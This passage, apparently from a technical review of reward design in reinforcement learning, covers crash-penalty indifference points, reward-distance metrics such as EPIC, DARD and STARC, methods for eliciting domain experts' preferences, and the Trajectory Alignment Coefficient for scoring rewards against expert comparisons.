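To compare the indifference point with human drivers, the researchers converted it into distance per crash. At that point, the car makes p / (1 − p) = 5.06 successful crossings for each crash, plus the half crossing that ends in the crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car travels about 0.11 km per crash.

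The other reward that passed the preference check, from a system called LeTS-Drive, has an indifference point of 0.9617, or 1.02 km per crash. The paper prints a crash return of −515.71, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342, and only the second figure produces the published indifference point.

The researchers roughly estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes once every 2,000 km. The collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to match even that rate. The comparison is not quite fair, because crossing an intersection is more dangerous than driving the same distance on an open road. But a penalty of 10 allows a crash on every sixth crossing, which no one would accept.

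The calculation also shows that the time limit affects how much risk is worthwhile, though whoever set it probably wasn't thinking about safety. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds in scenarios where the car's view was blocked. The penalty for waiting that long is 3 instead of 1, and if a safe crossing still took four seconds, driving would score better than waiting at any crash rate below 35%.

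Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. If the penalty is large, an unskilled agent may correctly learn that it earns more reward by not driving, and then it never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that the reward defines the task and shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or phasing in the full penalty as the agent improves.

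The check also needs an acceptable failure rate, which can come from human accident statistics or from a monetary value placed on a life. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million. If a trip were worth $20 more than staying at home and deaths were the only cost, the break-even point would be one death per 580,000 trips. Many tasks have no such figures, so a domain expert has to say which risks are worth taking. Even then, the check covers only one trade-off, so a reward function that treats crashes correctly may still be wrong about passenger comfort.

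### Distances from a correct reward

If a correct reward function is available, a program can compare a new one with it directly. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), introduced by Gleave and colleagues, does this while ignoring differences that never affect the optimal policy, namely potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive constant.

The user first chooses a set of transitions on which to compare the rewards. Each transition consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′, and they might come from recordings of an agent that acts at random. EPIC then converts each reward R to a standard form:

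$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mu(s') - \mu(s) - \gamma\,\bar\mu$$

Here μ(x) is the average reward for moving from state x to a randomly drawn state by a randomly drawn action, and μ̄ is the average of μ over randomly drawn starting states. The added terms remove any potential-based shaping. If shaping has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and the average potential is Φ̄, its total contribution to the standard form is

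$$[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)] + \gamma[\gamma\bar\Phi-\Phi(s')] - [\gamma\bar\Phi-\Phi(s)] - \gamma[\gamma\bar\Phi-\bar\Phi] = 0$$

Finally, EPIC computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over the chosen transitions and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, so training an agent on each would not reveal the difference. If the agent sometimes slips, the longer route away from the edge is worth taking under only one of them. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

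The researchers also proved a bound on the regret, which is the return (measured by the correct reward R) that an agent loses by following the best policy for the other reward:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

K measures how well the chosen transitions cover those the two optimal policies would produce. It is never less than 1 and can be very large, so the guarantee is useful only when the distance is small.

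In practice, EPIC predicted training results well. The researchers compared several rewards for the wall task with the correct one, using transitions from a random agent, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They then trained new agents on each reward.

| Reward | Distance (random data) | Distance (expert data) | Distance (mixed data) | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
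| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The researchers designed the Mirage reward to defeat the method. It matches the correct reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random agents rarely go there and experts almost never do, so the reward looks nearly perfect on their data. But an agent trained on it does about as badly as one trained on the worst reward in the table. Any check that only samples a reward's values, including training a policy, also misses faults outside the situations it tests.

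EPIC has a further problem with learned rewards. Its standard form combines randomly drawn states, so it includes impossible transitions, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A handwritten formula usually gives a sensible number even then, but a neural network that has never seen anything similar may return almost any value. Wulfe and colleagues therefore developed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which draws next states from a model of how the environment behaves:

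$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\nu(s') - \nu(s) - \gamma\,\kappa(s,s')$$

Here ν(x) is the average reward for a randomly drawn action in state x, with the next state drawn from the model. The last term uses κ(s, s′), the average reward for moving from a state that could follow s to one that could follow s′. The second of these states may not be able to follow the first, but the two are at least close together. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robotic arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. However, DARD requires a model of the environment, and the result may not hold if the environment changes.

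Skalse and colleagues wanted stronger guarantees. Their STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison) also depend on the environment, and they ignore one more harmless difference. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, paying 2 for one and 0 for the other is equivalent to paying 1 for both, because the average is the same. Two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only in this way, by potential-based shaping or by a positive scale factor. A STARC metric removes the first two differences with a function c, divides by the size n of the result to remove the scale, and measures the distance m between what is left:

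$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\ \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

If c(R) is zero everywhere, the metric skips the division. The distance gives an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case regret, so a small distance guarantees similar results and a large one means that some policy choice would lead to high regret. The upper limit covers all pairs of policies, whereas EPIC's covers only optimal ones. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC provides neither limit under their definition of regret. In their experiments, STARC metrics could track worst-case regret much more closely than EPIC and DARD.

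None of this helps a designer who has no correct reward to compare with. A designer who had one could train on it, unless it was too sparse or too slow to compute. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing the rewards that different methods have learned and placing more trust in larger clusters of similar ones. But several methods can share a mistake, just as most of the Hungry-Thirsty participants did when they rated states instead of adding up rewards. The distances are more useful to someone who already has an aligned reward and wants to confirm that a version that agents learn from faster still defines the same task.

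### Pass-or-fail tests and questions for the designer

Value alignment verification (Brown and colleagues, 2021) tests whether an agent is aligned with a person's values. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) list it among the methods that need a correct reward and return only pass or fail. Such a test would give little guidance to a designer revising a reward, because a revision that fixes nine faults out of ten still fails. The method also defines alignment in terms of optimal policies, so a reward that ranks three states A, C, B when the correct order is A, B, C could pass as long as A is always reachable.

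In *Expectation Alignment* (2024), a user proposes a reward because they believe maximising it will lead to certain results, and the reward is misspecified if the agent's policy doesn't produce them. The method uses possible causes of the mismatch to choose questions that help identify what the user intended. P25, for example, evidently expected an agent with those four numbers to eat. Asking whether the agent should ever stay at the water for a whole episode would have exposed the problem, but someone has to know enough to ask that question.

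Gleave and colleagues suggest checking learned rewards with interpretability methods, which try to show which inputs affect a model's output. If several rewards are close in EPIC distance, studying one in detail provides some assurance about the others.

A practitioner without a correct reward therefore has few ways to tell how far a given reward is from what the expert wants. Alignment scores such as the TAC are meant to measure this using only the expert's preferences. The table compares the checks available without them.

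| Check | What it needs | What it returns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the formula | The formula and discount factor | An opinion | How rewards add up over time |
| Training a policy | A simulator, an algorithm and a judge | Behaviour to assess | Faults that don't affect this agent in this environment |
| Preference comparison | Two runs that people clearly rank | Match or mismatch | Any pair that nobody thought to compare |
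| Indifference point | Three ranked runs and an acceptable failure rate | The failure rate at which a risk stops being worthwhile | All other trade-offs |
| EPIC | A correct reward and a set of transitions | A distance from 0 to 1 | Faults outside the chosen transitions |
| DARD | The same, plus a model of the environment | A distance from 0 to 1 | Faults that appear when the environment changes |
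| STARC | A correct reward and the environment's dynamics | A distance with limits on worst-case regret | Faults that appear when the environment changes |
| Value alignment verification | A correct reward | Pass or fail | The degree of misalignment and the ranking of imperfect behaviour |
| Expectation queries | A user who can answer questions about intent | A better estimate of what the user wants | Expectations that no question brings up |

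## What can a domain expert contribute, and how does it become a reward?

The simplest arrangement would be for domain experts to write the reward themselves. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested how well people without AI expertise can do this. It compared rewards with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true when a task ends, such as a suitcase's location.

### Rewards written by people without AI training

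The researchers recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. In the three tasks, a robot moved a suitcase, a robot stacked blocks, and a battery-powered car delivered a passenger. Each task had four or five actions and six or seven facts that could be true or false.

Fifteen participants watched a video of a behaviour and then wrote a goal and a reward that would produce it. They wrote the reward by filling in a table with a score for each combination of a fact and an action. The researchers used value iteration to find the best behaviour under those scores and compared it with the video. The other fifteen participants saw a finished goal or reward and chose which of three videos matched it. Two smaller studies then varied the writing task.

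| Task | People | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write it after watching a video | 15 | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| The same, with videos that mark when a fact stops being true | 5 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts alone | 15 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Predict the behaviour | 15 | 42 of 45 (93%) | 41 of 45 (91%) |

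Goals did badly in the first study because participants listed facts that were true during the task but not at the end. For example, they wrote that the robot should be holding the suitcase, although it puts the suitcase down before the end. The gap between goals and rewards closed once the videos showed facts becoming false. Rewards still took longer to specify, at 149 seconds on average compared with 82 for goals, and 87% of participants found goals easier.

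People without AI training wrote rewards about as well as they wrote goals, but more than half of the rewards in the main study were wrong. That is close to the failure rate of the practitioners in the Hungry-Thirsty study. The tasks were also easier, because nothing happened by chance, the agents couldn't get stuck in loops, and participants had already seen the behaviour they were supposed to specify.

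The participants who listed "holding the suitcase" treated a means as an end, as P25 did in Hungry-Thirsty. In a reward table, that mistake does little harm if the robot can't collect the points repeatedly. The study therefore suggests that domain experts can handle the notation but have more trouble foreseeing how rewards add up, which practitioners also struggle with.

### Five kinds of expert input

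An expert who doesn't write the reward can still provide the information that goes into it.

| Input | What it reveals | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives in words | Which outcomes matter | Takes little time, but gives no weights |
| Demonstrations | What an expert does in real situations | Skilled work or existing records; the reasons stay hidden |
| Comparisons of trajectories | Which of two runs is better, even if both failed | Many pairs, each with a one-word answer |
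| Comparisons with reasons | Which qualities influenced the choice | Slightly more work per pair, and usually a fixed list of reasons |
| Verbal criticism | Faults that nobody had thought to measure | A trained agent to watch, and someone to turn the words into numbers |

In medicine, patient records already provide many demonstrations. Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, to model how clinicians treat sepsis and set ventilators. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) warns that such methods rely heavily on the assumption that the expert behaved optimally. A doctor who left a ventilator setting alone overnight may have thought it was best, or may have been busy with another patient.

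A good decision may not be the only good one. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) uses oncologists' documented plans as a reference but acknowledges that other treatments may be equally defensible. Its reward therefore gives partial credit, and it penalizes choosing the wrong class of treatment much more than leaving out a secondary component. The agent also earns credit for gathering the information the decision required.

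Experts don't always stand by their own demonstrations. In the MUFASA project, researchers replayed air traffic controllers' earlier solutions to them, presented as automated advice. The controllers rejected 61 of 256 (23.8%), according to TU Delft. They may have been inconsistent or disliked taking advice from any source. Only inconsistency would make their demonstrations less reliable evidence of what they want. The demonstrations clearly carried some information, since Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, found that 16 professional controllers accepted advice more often, and responded faster, when it matched their own strategies.

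Comparisons require less of the expert, who only has to recognise the better run. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that they also allow learning from imperfect behaviour. In a study of a simulated spacecraft landing by Muslimani and colleagues, one of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. When both landings failed, the expert preferred a quick crash to one that wasted fuel by hovering first, a preference that a set of good demonstrations would not have included.

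### Do reasons add anything?

A comparison doesn't show why the expert preferred one run. If the preferred run took a path that was both shorter and further from the obstacles, either quality could explain the choice.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected reasons along with choices. In their simulator, a ground robot drives to a goal around obstacles. The dataset has 350 comparisons, each tagged with reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". A small neural network learned to predict both the choice and the tags from the same internal description of a clip. The tags therefore affect the learned reward only indirectly, and choosing "safe clearance" doesn't set a weight on clearance.

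The researchers multiplied the learned reward by 0.1 or 0.2, added it to an ordinary task reward and trained policies on the total. They also tested regularisation, which penalised large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next and required no extra work from the expert. Three annotators then compared runs without knowing which policy had produced them.

| Learned reward | Success rate (0.1 / 0.2) | Annotators' preference rate (0.1 / 0.2) |
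|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% / 65.0% | 33.1% / 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% / 68.3% | 65.4% / 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% / 81.7% | 68.3% / 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% / 73.3% | 67.2% / 80.0% |

Adding reasons to choices helped considerably when there was no regularisation. But regularisation helped at least as much, and once it was in place, adding reasons made almost no difference to the annotators' judgements. Reasons did increase the robot's average distance from obstacles both with and without regularisation, but in one of these settings the increase was smaller than the variation between runs. With so few annotators and test scenes, the smaller differences in the table could easily be noise. A team with little expert time should probably try regularisation first.

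There are other ways to collect reasons besides tags from a fixed list. In the user study for *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), participants compared mushrooms as a whole, compared them feature by feature, and described them in their own words.

Verbal criticism also lets the expert mention something that isn't on any list. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), for instance, a person's comments on trained racing agents guide the next round of rewards. Someone still has to check that each comment ended up in the reward formula. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends keeping a record that links every stakeholder's statement to a reward term and to the resulting behaviour.

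### From objectives to weights in a driving task

Objectives are the quickest to collect but the furthest from a usable formula. Shi and Knox propose a three-step procedure for turning objectives into a formula, with driving as their example.

In the first step, the designer lists everything the expert wants from a trip and keeps asking why each item matters until the answers lead to nothing more basic. The designer then finds a way to measure each basic objective.

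| What people say first | Why it matters | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | To save time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | To save money | Trip cost |
| Drive safely, drive smoothly | To prevent collisions and discomfort | Peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), and passenger satisfaction |

Asking experts why they want a behavior helps separate ends from means. A car rewarded for avoiding traffic may take a detour that is slower than the traffic jam. Rewarding it for saving time instead removes that incentive.

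The expert is also needed to help choose measures. Peak acceleration, for example, would detect a crash into a wall but could miss a slow collision with a cyclist. Shi and Knox suggest using several different measures when an agent could exploit a single one, so that the easiest way to score well on all of them is to do roughly what the expert wanted.

The second step removes redundant measures. The designer draws a diagram of which measures cause which others and gives each measure a cost. A measure counts as covered if it is in the reward, or if it has causes in the diagram and all of them are covered.

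Suppose that trip duration and jerk are the only causes of passenger satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction with a survey costs 10 units, and measuring trip duration, trip cost and jerk costs 1 unit each. The designer can drop the survey, which reduces the total from 13 units to 3, because the rule counts satisfaction as covered by its causes. If cabin temperature also affects satisfaction and costs 2 units to measure, the lowest-cost choice is to add temperature, for a total of 5 units.

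Shi and Knox prove that finding the cheapest set is equivalent to a standard network problem that computers can solve quickly. But the proof assumes the diagram is correct. If the expert forgot that passengers also dislike swaying in bends, the reward would not discourage swaying, whereas the survey would have recorded that dislike. Replacing an outcome with its causes also moves the reward back towards specifying how to do the task, which Knox advises against elsewhere.

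### Finding the weights by asking questions

In the third step, the expert answers questions about pairs of imaginary trips. The reward is a weighted sum of the chosen measures, so every answer rules out some of the possible weights. If x is the list of measurements for a trip and w is the list of weights, an answer means that

$$w \cdot (x_{\text{preferred}} - x_{\text{other}}) \ge 0$$

A simple reward might have two positive weights, one for each minute saved and one for each hard stop avoided. Multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change which behavior the reward favors, so only their ratio matters. That ratio determines the direction of the weight vector, and the designer can choose each question so that the expert's answer halves the range of directions still possible.

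| Question | Trip A | Trip B | Expert's choice | A hard stop is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute faster | One fewer hard stop | B | More than 1 minute |
| 2 | 2.4 minutes faster | One fewer hard stop | A | 1 to 2.4 minutes |
| 3 | 1.5 minutes faster | One fewer hard stop | B | 1.5 to 2.4 minutes |

In the drawing below, each point is a pair of weights. The digits mark the line where each question cuts the region, and the shaded wedge contains the weights that fit all three answers.

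```
Weight on each hard stop avoided
|              2########3           1
|           2#######3         1
|         2#####3       1
|      2####3     1
|    2##3   1
| 2#3 1
+---------------------------------------
              Weight on each minute saved
```

The possible directions cover 90 degrees at first and about 11 after three answers, and would cover less than a tenth of a degree after ten. With more weights, the region has more dimensions, and existing algorithms choose a cut through a suitably defined centre. The number of questions then grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the logarithm of the precision required, a bound Shi and Knox take from earlier work on optimisation.

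Their paper reports no experiments, so nobody knows yet how well people handle such questions. One advantage is that the trips can be made up, so the designer needs no simulator and can round the numbers to make them easier to read. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) presents a method that also learns from preferences without running an agent.

Shi and Knox present it as a strength that the answers can never conflict, because each question is about weights that are still possible. But this also prevents the procedure from detecting mistakes. If the expert answers question 1 wrongly, the procedure permanently rules out the correct weights. At an error rate of 5% per question, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 questions is 64%. Late mistakes matter little because the remaining region is small by then, but an early one can ruin the result. Repeating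 some of the early questions would catch some of these early mistakes.

A weighted sum also lets gains on one term offset losses on any other. Under any fixed weights, enough saved minutes will make up for a hard stop or a collision. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* advises against expressing absolute clinical exclusions only as large penalties, since an agent can still violate them if it gains enough reward elsewhere.

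### A ventilator reward designed with clinicians

*IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which clinicians helped design a reward for choosing ventilator settings in intensive care. The project has 15 medical and technical partners in Europe. Earlier systems mostly rewarded survival, which is a poor measure of how well the ventilator was set because it depends heavily on the patient's underlying illness.

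Together with clinicians, the researchers chose two objectives. The main one is to shorten the time on the ventilator, because long ventilation increases the risk of infection and lung injury. The second is to keep measurements such as blood oxygen and heart rate within safe ranges. For the main objective, they used ventilator-free days (VFD), an established measure in clinical trials. With a 30-day limit, a patient who comes off the ventilator for good after 5 days and survives has 25 ventilator-free days. The reward at each step is

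$$r = r_{\text{range}} - 1 + w\,\frac{\text{VFD}}{30}$$

$r_{\text{range}}$ is the weighted share of seven measurements in their safe range, and w sets the importance of ventilator-free days. The −1 is a time penalty, meant to stop the agent from prolonging ventilation just to collect rewards for safe readings.

Physicians helped to identify the measurements and their safe ranges, such as a blood pH of 7.3 to 7.45. The formula then adds some judgements of its own:

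- A reading is either in range or out of range. A pH of 7.29 costs exactly as much as a pH of 6.9, which is life-threatening.
- Three of the seven measurements concern blood oxygen, and they account for half of the total weight. They tend to rise and fall together, so this is the kind of redundancy that Shi and Knox's second step is meant to find.
- A patient who comes off the ventilator after 5 days and dies on day 15 gets 10 ventilator-free days. So does a patient who spends 20 days on the ventilator and survives. Some researchers give every patient who dies a zero. Yousuf and colleagues chose differently in order to distinguish patients who died on the ventilator from those who had come off it first.

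Adding up the rewards can also favor longer ventilation, which is the opposite of the main objective. Yousuf and colleagues apply the VFD term at every step to keep it in balance with the term for safe ranges. With one step per day and w = 1, the return for a surviving patient whose readings are always in range is 5 × 25/30 = 4.2 if the patient comes off the ventilator after 5 days, and 10 × 20/30 = 6.7 if the patient comes off after 10 days.

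Discounting corrects the order only if a reward five days away counts for less than a quarter of an immediate one. Readings outside the safe range also help, because they reduce the reward for each extra day. Adding the VFD term only once, at the end, would rank these two patients correctly. Clinicians can say that 5 days on a ventilator is better than 10, but a practitioner has to check that the total reward gives the same ranking.

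Experts can also review a reward function after it is designed. In *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift*, a physiotherapist examined the reward function of a program that plans exercises for stroke patients, then judged its recommendations in 72 cases. The physiotherapist had to choose an action before seeing the program's choice, so the program could not influence the answer. *Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation* proposes involving people earlier, by having the clinician and the patient define the reward together.

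### What does a preference between two runs mean?

An expert who says one short clip is better than another may be judging what happened in them or how sensible the decisions were. The designer of a program that learns from these judgments has to assume one or the other.

Most such programs assume that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question this with an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one clip, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In another, a car escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because its crash comes after the clip ends, while the scrape in the second brings a small penalty. Most people would surely prefer the second.

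The researchers propose that people compare regret instead, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. When nothing happens by chance, the regret of a clip σ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

Here V*(s) is the best return obtainable from state s. A clip has a regret of 0 if every action in it was the best available.

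Suppose a delivery van receives a reward of −1 for each move, 0 instead if the move lands on a coin, and 50 for the move that reaches its destination. The van starts six moves away, so the best possible return is 45. The table compares two clips of three moves each.

| Clip | Partial return | Best return still to come | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives towards the destination | −3 | 48 | 45 − 45 = 0 |
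| Drives away from it and reaches a coin | −2 | 42 | 45 − 40 = 5 |

Both models use the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) to turn the difference d between two clips into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Under partial return, d is 1, so the model predicts that people will prefer the coin 73% of the time. Under regret, d is 5, so the model predicts that they will prefer driving towards the destination 99% of the time.

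The choice of model affects what a program can learn. If both clips in every pair have the same length, adding 2 to the reward for every step leaves all the differences in partial return unchanged, so a program that assumes people judge by partial return can't distinguish the maze reward of −1 per step from the faulty version that gives +1. Adding 2 does change regret, because regret takes into account what the agent could still achieve. If people judge by regret but the program assumes partial return, it learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats that as the reward, which is the mistake named in the title of *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023).

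To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught a delivery game to people recruited online and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Participants learned the rewards as dollar amounts. The cross-entropy loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Regret therefore gave a typical answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts individual answers well. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is more reasonable for domain experts than for beginners.

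### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to get people to answer in the way a preference model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits people's answers.

They used three methods, mostly in the same delivery game. Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret while they chose, which isn't possible in real projects because the reward isn't known yet. Others learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback. For a third group, only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted people's choices.

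| Method | Target model | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in one game, choosing in another | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training in one game, choosing in another | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
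| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

People can clearly learn to judge by partial return, and even changing the question they are asked shifts their judgments partway towards it. Shifting their judgments towards regret is harder, partly because they are already closer to it. Participants who learned to calculate regret in one game and then had to learn a second game found it harder to concentrate, and their answers fitted the regret model no better than the control group's.

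In a further experiment with random teleporting tunnels, new questions did not significantly move people towards the intended models, and one significantly moved them towards a different model.

Better agreement with the model usually led to better learned rewards. The exception was people who had learned to judge by partial return. Their answers fitted that model well, but the rewards learned from those answers performed worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the dataset had too few pairs in which one clip reached the end of the task early. Without such pairs, the program cannot easily determine the constant that separates a reward of −1 per step from one of +1.

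These results are less certain than they look. Apart from the experiment that showed people the numbers, each group had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests treated each person's roughly 50 answers as independent. The researchers excluded many participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The training may have improved people's understanding, but the uneven exclusions may also have left the groups with different kinds of people.

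### Does this change what people say they want?

An obvious objection to these methods is that they lead experts to express preferences that aren't their own. The researchers say they change only how people express their reward, not the reward itself. They had good reason to say this about their experiments, because everyone had learned the same dollar values. But a real expert's reward is unknown, so nobody could check whether the training had changed it.

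After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average rating was 6.3 in the regret group and 4.2 in the partial-return group. The partial-return group had learned not to choose a path just because the van seemed likely to do better later, but many evidently thought the van's later prospects mattered. Their answers fitted the model partly because they had set aside their own judgement.

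The objection is weaker when only the question changes. "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous, because a doctor comparing two cases might prefer the one with the sounder treatment or the one in which the patient recovered, perhaps by luck. Asking which treatment decision was better makes it clear which judgement the doctor should give. The program then has to interpret the answer as a judgement of the decision.

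It is also unclear how often people have a settled preference to protect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often have no settled opinion and form one only when asked. If so, the standard question also influences their opinions. In the paper's data on harmful content, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Experts may be more consistent when they judge their own work, although the air traffic controllers' rejections are a reason for caution.

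A sensible compromise is to ask experts a precise question, avoid training them to follow a rule they disagree with, and show them the behaviour that the learned reward produces. If they reject that behaviour, getting their answers to agree better with the model has not helped.

### When experts disagree

Experts may disagree because some are less skilled, or because they want different things. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) presents a method meant to separate the two. The method estimates both the reward and the clinician's competence from cases in which the clinician overrides a program's recommendation. Providing this data takes no extra time, since clinicians make these decisions anyway.

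*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns how far to trust each of several experts and can reverse the answers of someone who is consistently wrong. Its tests used simulated experts whose correct answers were known. The method also needs a reliable majority, which is a serious restriction because it cannot distinguish a specialist who correctly notices a danger that colleagues have missed from an unreliable expert.

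Data cannot show who is right when people want different things. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that treating more patients can conflict with continuity of care, and that a reward for short hospital stays can encourage doctors to discharge patients too early. A manager and a nurse could reasonably weight these goals differently. The paper also warns that a language model's fluent summary of everyone's wishes may hide these conflicts. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* instead models patients' and providers' conflicting preferences explicitly, though so far only in simulation.

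Combining experts' answers to Shi and Knox's questions could also hide a disagreement. Suppose one expert thinks avoiding a hard stop is worth 2 minutes and another thinks it is worth half a minute. If the first expert answers questions 1 and 3 in the driving example and the second answers question 2, their answers match the table, and the result is 1.5 to 2.4 minutes, with no sign that the second expert would reject it. If each expert answers a separate series of three questions, the ranges are 1.5 to 2.4 minutes for the first and about 0.4 to 0.7 for the second. The people responsible for the car can then see that they have a choice to make.

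## How does an alignment score measure agreement with an expert?

An expert's comparisons can also be used to check a reward that a practitioner has already written. The practitioner collects the comparisons once, then counts how many each new version of the reward matches. This takes seconds and requires no new training run. Unlike EPIC and the other distances, it also doesn't require the correct reward. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* proposed the best-known score of this kind, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), and Muslimani and colleagues (2025) then proved its main properties.

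### From comparisons to a score

The expert looks at pairs of trajectories and marks one of each pair as better, or both as equally good. The practitioner computes the return of every trajectory under the reward and discount factor being tested, which puts the same pairs in order. Kendall's tau-b, the rank correlation that Booth and colleagues used to compare training settings, then measures how well the two sets of judgements match:

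$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

| Symbol | Pairs it counts |
|---|---|
| P | The expert and the reward favour the same trajectory |
| Q | The expert and the reward favour opposite trajectories |
| X₀ | The returns are equal, but the expert has a favourite |
| Y₀ | The expert has no favourite, but the returns differ |

A pair that is tied on both sides doesn't count at all.

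Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q)/(P + Q), and the reward agrees with the expert on a share (1 + TAC)/2 of the pairs. A TAC of 0.5 therefore means agreement on three out of four pairs, and a TAC of 0 means agreement on half, the same as the average result of tossing a coin.

Ties matter most for sparse rewards, which often give the same return to every failed run. For example, an expert might prefer one trajectory in each of ten pairs. If a sparse reward orders eight pairs correctly and ties the other two, its score is 8/√(10 × 8) = 0.89. If it ordered those two pairs wrongly, its score would be 0.6. A reward that gives every trajectory the same return has no score, because the formula becomes 0/0.

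The expert can either rank a whole set of trajectories or compare only some of the pairs. Ranking twelve trajectories takes only about 30 comparisons, although they make 66 pairs, because an expert who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. This assumes that the expert's judgements are consistent. If the expert prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can match all three answers, and the best possible score is 0.33.

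The expert can also compare distributions of trajectories, such as "a car that crashes on one drive in ten". The practitioner then uses the expected return instead of the return of a single run.

### A car that sometimes crashes

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with the driving example from the first section, in which the reward favours a car that crashes on 10% of its drives (the "risky car" in the table) over one that stays parked.

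| Pair (return) | Expert favours | Higher return | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive (10), parked (0) | Safe drive | Safe drive | Yes |
| Safe drive (10), risky car (4) | Safe drive | Safe drive | Yes |
| Safe drive (10), crash (−50) | Safe drive | Safe drive | Yes |
| Parked (0), risky car (4) | Parked | Risky car | No |
| Parked (0), crash (−50) | Parked | Parked | Yes |
| Risky car (4), crash (−50) | Risky car | Risky car | Yes |

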